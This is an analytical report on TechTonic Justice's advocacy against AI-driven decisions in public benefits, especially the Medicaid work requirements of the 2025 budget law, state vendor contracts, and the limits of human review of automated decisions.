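The estimates also leave out the benefits of AI. De Liban (2025) wrote in *Austerity Intelligence*, an essay published that June, that no use of AI had made work, homes, medical care, schooling or public benefits easier to get on a scale that matches its harms.

Automatic Medicaid renewal is an obvious candidate. Software checks the information a state already has and extends coverage without requiring a form if the person still qualifies. It matches data using fixed rules, so it counts as AI under De Liban's own definition, and it spares people the paperwork that caused many of them to lose their benefits. One of the National Health Law Program's complaints about Texas was that the state's system did not reliably renew coverage this way.

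*We All Hate AI*, an April 2026 article in The Nation, treats the Medicaid estimate of 73 million as the number of people enrolled. If that is right, the figure includes only people the enrolment systems approved and leaves out those they wrongly rejected. It would be inconsistent to count all these people when measuring AI's reach but ignore their approvals when measuring its benefits.

This does not prove De Liban wrong, because he was writing about improved access, and caseworkers might have approved the same people without software. A proper test would compare how many eligible people keep their coverage with and without automatic renewal, and weigh any gain against the number of people the same systems wrongly remove. De Liban's essay does not make that comparison. It draws on his twelve years of seeing clients lose benefits, and a legal aid lawyer rarely hears from people whose renewal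 went through.

De Liban was more cautious three months later. He and Quay-de la Vallee wrote that well-designed and properly governed systems can reduce administrative work and improve service. They cited, among other examples, a chatbot that helped people on Arizona's Medicaid programme update their addresses before renewal. They also warned that a chatbot's wrong answer can cause someone to lose benefits or be accused of fraud. In housing, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found both benefits and risks in tools for tenant screening and rent-setting.

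### How the press has used the number

De Liban soon dropped the word "essentially". In *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* he wrote that 92 million low-income people have "some key aspect of life decided by AI". Consortium News, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Punishing Low-Income Americans* (2025), and Common Dreams carried the same article, so they don't independently confirm the number. CXOTalk's introduction to its interview with him went further, describing AI as making "life-altering decisions for 92 million Americans", but the estimates don't show that every one of those decisions was life-altering.

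The Nation also left out "essentially" when it quoted the total. It wrote that nearly 14 million people on disability benefits are subject to decisions shaped by AI, without mentioning that the estimate included planned uses. It reported that Michigan accused more than 60,000 people, that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong, and that no human reviewed any of them. The state's review covered more than 60,000 cases but fewer than 50,000 people, and investigators had handled over a third of those cases. The 93 percent came from an earlier review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full review's figures work out to a reversal rate of about 70 percent.

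## What has TechTonic Justice done since the launch, and with whom?

Since its launch report, TechTonic Justice has published mostly practical advice, much of it about Medicaid. Its main partners are the National Health Law Program and Upturn, which run the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub with it. De Liban helped found the Hub while he was at Legal Aid.

### Guides

TechTonic Justice wrote *Tips for Identifying AI Use* for people who suspect that software played a part in a decision about them. The *Resources* page on its website says that officials, landlords, employers and schools seldom announce their use of AI. The guide is meant to help people find out whether AI was used and work out what they can do about it.

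TechTonic Justice's *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* (2025) is for charities and government agencies whose boards, funders or vendors are pressing them to adopt AI. De Liban announced it that August as a way to slow "thoughtless AI adoption", and TechTonic Justice called it "a critic's guide".

It begins by asking what the organisation wants AI to do and whether AI is a legitimate way to do it. TechTonic Justice says AI is not a legitimate way to cut public benefits, accuse low-income people of fraud, decide who is eligible for services, or deliver sensitive medical or legal information. It argues that such uses have failed repeatedly, with devastating results.

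An organisation considering another use then has to examine the seller's promises. It has to ask whether its own staff could achieve the same gains without AI, whether anyone independent can confirm that the product works, who chose the data and the criteria, and whether it will be able to see them. It also has to check whether the contract defines failure and lets the organisation demand changes or sue.

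TechTonic Justice also wants the clients and staff who will live with the system to have a formal role in the decision, including the chance to oppose it. It asks whether the organisation considering the AI could still do the job if it had to switch the AI off, and whether any savings would remain after the cost of monitoring, complaints and appeals. The question about savings is probably the most useful to a sceptical manager, because a vendor's estimate is unlikely to include those costs.

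The guide has no matching question about the downsides of not using AI, such as the weeks an applicant may wait for an overworked office to open their file. The Hub later linked to the guide in its advice to states, but there is no evidence so far that an organisation changed its plans because of it.

### The 2025 Medicaid law

In 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that for the first time obliges states to impose Medicaid work requirements. Arkansas had chosen to impose them in 2018. States must have them in place by 1 January 2027, according to Justice in Aging, a legal advocacy group for older people. Code for America's *Implementing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2025) explains that the rules cover adults aged 19 to 64 who have Medicaid through its expansion to people on low incomes, and who are not pregnant, disabled or eligible on other grounds.

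A person generally has to complete 80 hours a month of work or another approved activity, such as volunteering, or earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Some people are exempt, including those who are "medically frail" or care for a disabled person. States check when someone applies and again at renewal.

A state will turn down applicants, and remove current recipients, who do not "verifiably" meet the work requirement (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026). A man who works full time but cannot document it is therefore treated the same as a man who does not work. The law also bars people who lose Medicaid this way from the tax credits that make private insurance affordable. The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirements to reduce Medicaid enrolment by 5.3 million by 2034, according to Machledt (2025), a policy expert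 at the National Health Law Program.

### The Hub's advice to states

In January 2026, the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub published *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* for state agencies. A procedural termination is a loss of coverage over paperwork, whether or not the person still qualifies.

The Hub reasons that some people will drop out every time they have to deal with the system. It therefore recommends that states check compliance only once every six months and look back over a single month, the shortest period the law allows. It says states should look for exemptions first, because someone with a permanent disability may then never have to report work. The Hub also urges states to use an optional exception for places with high unemployment. It cites an estimate that 158 counties could qualify, exempting as many as 1.4 million people.

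States can automate much of the checking. They already have wage records, food assistance records and medical claims, and the law requires them to use reliable information they hold before asking anyone for more. But gig workers are often missing from employment databases, and many people have no document showing that they are frail or look after a relative. The main database of hours worked, Equifax's The Work Number, is expensive and contains errors that people struggle to correct. When there are no records, the Hub wants states to accept people's own statements if the rules permit.

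It also wants states never to treat missing data as proof that someone has failed. Suppose a woman delivers meals for an app and looks after her disabled father, and the state's records show that she earned $300 last month. A state that relied on that figure alone would end her insurance. Under the Hub's approach, the state would conclude only that it did not know enough, ask about caring responsibilities in plain words, accept her answer and exempt her.

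The Hub is much warier of more complex software. It advises against using AI to decide whether people comply, and against algorithms that "flag" the medically frail, which would be hard to understand and would not help people without medical records. If a vendor proposes a chatbot to relieve the phone lines, the Hub suggests that the state might first improve its website or hire people to answer a chat line.

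Before launching the system, states should let Medicaid recipients test the forms and notices, since terms such as "exemption" and "good cause" have confused people in earlier research. Once the system is running, states should track where people give up, how many document uploads fail and why people lose coverage, and publish the results. The most encouraging precedent is Missouri, where advocates worked with Upturn to examine a proposed home care algorithm and found serious unintended effects, which the state reduced before introducing the algorithm.

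The Hub compares Georgia and North Carolina to show the effects of complicated rules. Georgia's Medicaid programme with work requirements spent more than $54 million, or 67.5 percent of its total spending, on administration from the start of fiscal year 2021 to March 2025. By November 2025 it had enrolled 11,600 people. North Carolina, a state of similar size and income, expanded Medicaid without work requirements and enrolled more than 687,000. The enrolment gap is striking, but the spending share is a little unfair to Georgia because it includes more than two years of preparation before the programme opened in July 2023.

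The federal government issued detailed rules on 1 June 2026, and the Hub responded with a supplement on automating verification, which the National Health Law Program dates to 3 October, 90 days before the deadline. The Hub advises involving recipients before a design is final, but by October many states must have been past that point. The supplement could still help them correct mistakes after launch. No evidence has emerged that any state has adopted either document's recommendations.

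### Helping to run a policy it opposes

The Hub says the law "will do nothing more than penalize people who are already struggling". Yet it offers a 25-page guide to carrying out the law, and in its summary of the guide, it calls automation "imperative" for reducing the burden (Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub).

Helping states limit the damage from Medicaid work requirements seems right, though one can object that good advice makes a bad policy last longer. In Arkansas, visible failures turned legislators against the home care algorithm, and a work requirement that runs smoothly will produce fewer of them. But those failures would take insurance from people who have not agreed to lose it to help discredit the policy. The Hub cites a finding that 70 percent of adults removed from Medicaid after the pandemic became uninsured. De Liban's office got the Arkansas work requirements stopped in court,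 but that will be harder to repeat now that Congress has written them into federal law. The Hub also asks states to record the law's consequences, which would still give opponents evidence to use against it.

The advice is harder to reconcile with TechTonic Justice's other guide, in which the group told agencies in August 2025 that using AI to decide eligibility was illegitimate. Five months later, the Hub recommended software that does part of that job. The Hub avoids an open contradiction by distinguishing "simple automation" from AI, but De Liban's usual definition of AI covers both.

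A more consistent principle would be that software may approve people but never reject them, and most of the Hub's advice fits it. De Liban has also said that he finds AI more defensible when it approves care. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses Through Effective Implementation* likewise describes automatic checks as the most effective way to protect eligible people. But software that only approves people still determines who has to do the paperwork. If it cannot confirm that a woman works, she gets a request for documents and may lose her insurance if she misses it.

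### The companies behind the systems

The Hub's partners have also collected states' contracts with the companies that run their eligibility systems and published them on an interactive map, which was online by early September 2026. The National Health Law Program built the map and obtained contracts through public records requests and online research, with help from the other two organisations. Ralph Martinez, a technologist at TechTonic Justice, supported the project.

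The National Health Law Program's *New NHeLP Map Reveals the Private Companies Profiting from State Medicaid Eligibility* reports that Deloitte has contracts in most states and that problems involving Deloitte-run software caused about 100,000 Texans to lose coverage in three months. Shandra Hartly, a lawyer at the programme, complains that states pay vendors to repair flaws in the vendors' own systems, sometimes after another state has already paid for the same fix.

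Contracts could prevent some of this, and the Hub's January guide lists terms that states should demand. A vendor's misreading of a policy should count as a defect, so that the state doesn't pay extra to correct it. The state should have an "off switch" to stop terminations when something goes wrong, and a readable record of the rules applied in each case. The Hub also suggests considering other vendors, preferably nonprofit or public-benefit companies whose software any state can reuse.

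The federal government is more optimistic about the existing vendors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Pledges from Medicaid Technology Companies to Support Community Engagement Implementation* (2026) lists free and discounted products to help states implement the work requirements, which the agency calls "community engagement." The agency argues that ready-made technology can help states prepare on time and at less cost to taxpayers, and may make things easier for recipients. Deloitte offered to make the core changes for $2 million in each state whose eligibility system it supports, without raising its maintenance fees as a result. Optum, whose nurses carried out assessments in Arkansas, offered a free software licence through 2028.

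Deloitte promised tools that any state could reuse and a national centre for sharing lessons, which might reduce the duplication Hartly describes. But none of the published pledges includes an off switch or free correction of the vendor's errors. The agency says it does not endorse the products and has not determined that they meet federal requirements.

The discounts can also be less generous than they look. Gainwell would install its system for $2 million, then charge $50 a year for each person it has to verify, or $5 million a year for a state with 100,000 such people. Conduent offers an AI tool that flags applications likely to be fraudulent, which is very close to a use that TechTonic Justice's decision guide rules out.

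The government has the better argument on timing. A state that started looking for a new vendor in January 2026 had less than a year to hire one and rebuild software that millions of people rely on. Most states could more realistically seek better terms from their current vendor.

### The public argument

While Congress was debating the law, De Liban and Trevor Hawkins, his colleague from Legal Aid, wrote an essay about it for The New York Times, *We Saw Medicaid Work Requirements Up Close. You Don’t Want This Chaos*. It appeared on 8 June 2025, according to TechTonic Justice. They argued that many of the Republicans pushing for work requirements probably had no idea what it takes to comply with them. In a post about the essay, De Liban wrote that up to 14 million people would lose their insurance. The Congressional Budget Office expects a much smaller drop in enrolment, of 5.3 million. Congress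 passed the requirements in early July. Later that month, on the interview programme Amanpour and Company, De Liban discussed what other states could learn from Arkansas.

Four days before the Times essay, the website Tech Policy Press published his *Austerity Intelligence*, which sets out a broader political strategy. De Liban's premise is that voting, protesting and going to meetings take time, energy and money. A person who has just lost food assistance will spend her days on the phone or in line at a food bank and have little left for politics. He argues that AI therefore weakens democracy when officials and companies use it to take resources from people who already have few.

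His strategy has four parts. Legal aid lawyers, organisers and social service workers would first help people survive the immediate harm. The people most affected would then build power together, joining campaigns on issues such as housing, workers' rights and the environment. Advocates would insist that AI is an illegitimate way to make important decisions about people's lives. Finally, they would work towards an egalitarian democracy that guarantees basic rights and uses technology to support them.

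The advice on Medicaid clearly belongs to the first part. The last part is hardly more than a sentence in the essay, and TechTonic Justice has published little that develops it. De Liban supports the third by arguing that people can generally challenge human decision-makers more easily than AI. That is often true of a single decision, because a person can question a caseworker about her reasons, but it is less true of a pattern of decisions. A lawyer who obtains a formula can show that it treats everyone wrongly in the same way, as happened in Arkansas, whereas a hundred caseworkers may each make a different mistake.

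### Is human review enough?

Many policymakers propose the simpler remedy of having a person check the AI's recommendations. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, including the White House's. He doubts that it is enough to keep officials accountable.

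In September 2025, the Hub and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, published *Rethinking the Loop*, which De Liban wrote with the Center's Quay-de la Vallee. *Rethinking the Loop* draws on a workshop with benefits recipients, advocates, officials and experts. It cites research showing that people who use an algorithm's advice struggle to judge its accuracy, even after training. Reviewers may also trust the software despite warning signs. Appeals don't reliably solve the problem, because hearing officers often defer to the system or have no other criteria left for reaching a different answer.

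They still regard human oversight as necessary, with good reason. A reviewer can notice circumstances that the designers did not foresee. Constitutional due process already entitles people who lose benefits to an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. In Michigan, the state later reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings its computer had made alone, compared with 44 percent of those it had passed to an investigator. The gap is consistent with the investigators having helped but does not prove it, because the two sets of cases may have differed. The 44 percent reversal rate is also a good reason not to rely on human oversight alone.

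Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people involved much earlier, starting with the decision whether to use AI at all. Recipients would help shape the system, and staff would have the time, information and authority to overrule it or shut it down. This approach is sensible but largely untested, and it would be expensive for agencies that bought the software to save money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research does not yet show which kinds of oversight work best in public benefits, or what training reviewers need.

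### Organising, training and hiring

TechTonic Justice has begun teaching its approach to other lawyers. On 14 May 2026 two of its staff, senior attorney Susan Garcia Nofi and organising strategist Andrea Reyes, spoke at the Equal Justice Conference, a national meeting for people who provide free legal help. Their 75-minute session was about combining legal work with community organising, using campaigns against harmful AI as the example. According to the session's description, legal organisations have long considered organising too unfamiliar or risky, but lawsuits alone are not enough to address the injustices their clients now face.

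The results of this side of the work are hard to find. TechTonic Justice's *National Communications Director* (2026), a job advertisement from July, describes the organisation's growth and plans in detail but does not say how many people it has trained. No lawsuit it supported or law it helped to change has come to light. There may be some, since a legal aid office that wins a case has no particular reason to publicise who helped it. The advertisement names workers' rights, housing and schools as main areas of work alongside public benefits, but no joint events with unions have come to light. The partners in its published work are mostly specialists in health law and technology policy.

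Its growth is much better documented. De Liban was looking for a sixth staff member in August 2025 and a thirteenth by July 2026. The newer roles include a "Story Fellow" with a background in journalism. The advertisement for a communications director, at $120,000 to $140,000 a year, ranks low-income communities first and policymakers fourth among the audiences to reach.

TechTonic Justice now also works at state level in Arkansas and California. It has advertised for an organising director in each state and a civil rights attorney in California. The directors would build coalitions and develop local leaders. The *California State Organizing Director* posting mentions a possible expansion into the Northwest, and the Arkansas director would prepare for one across the South.
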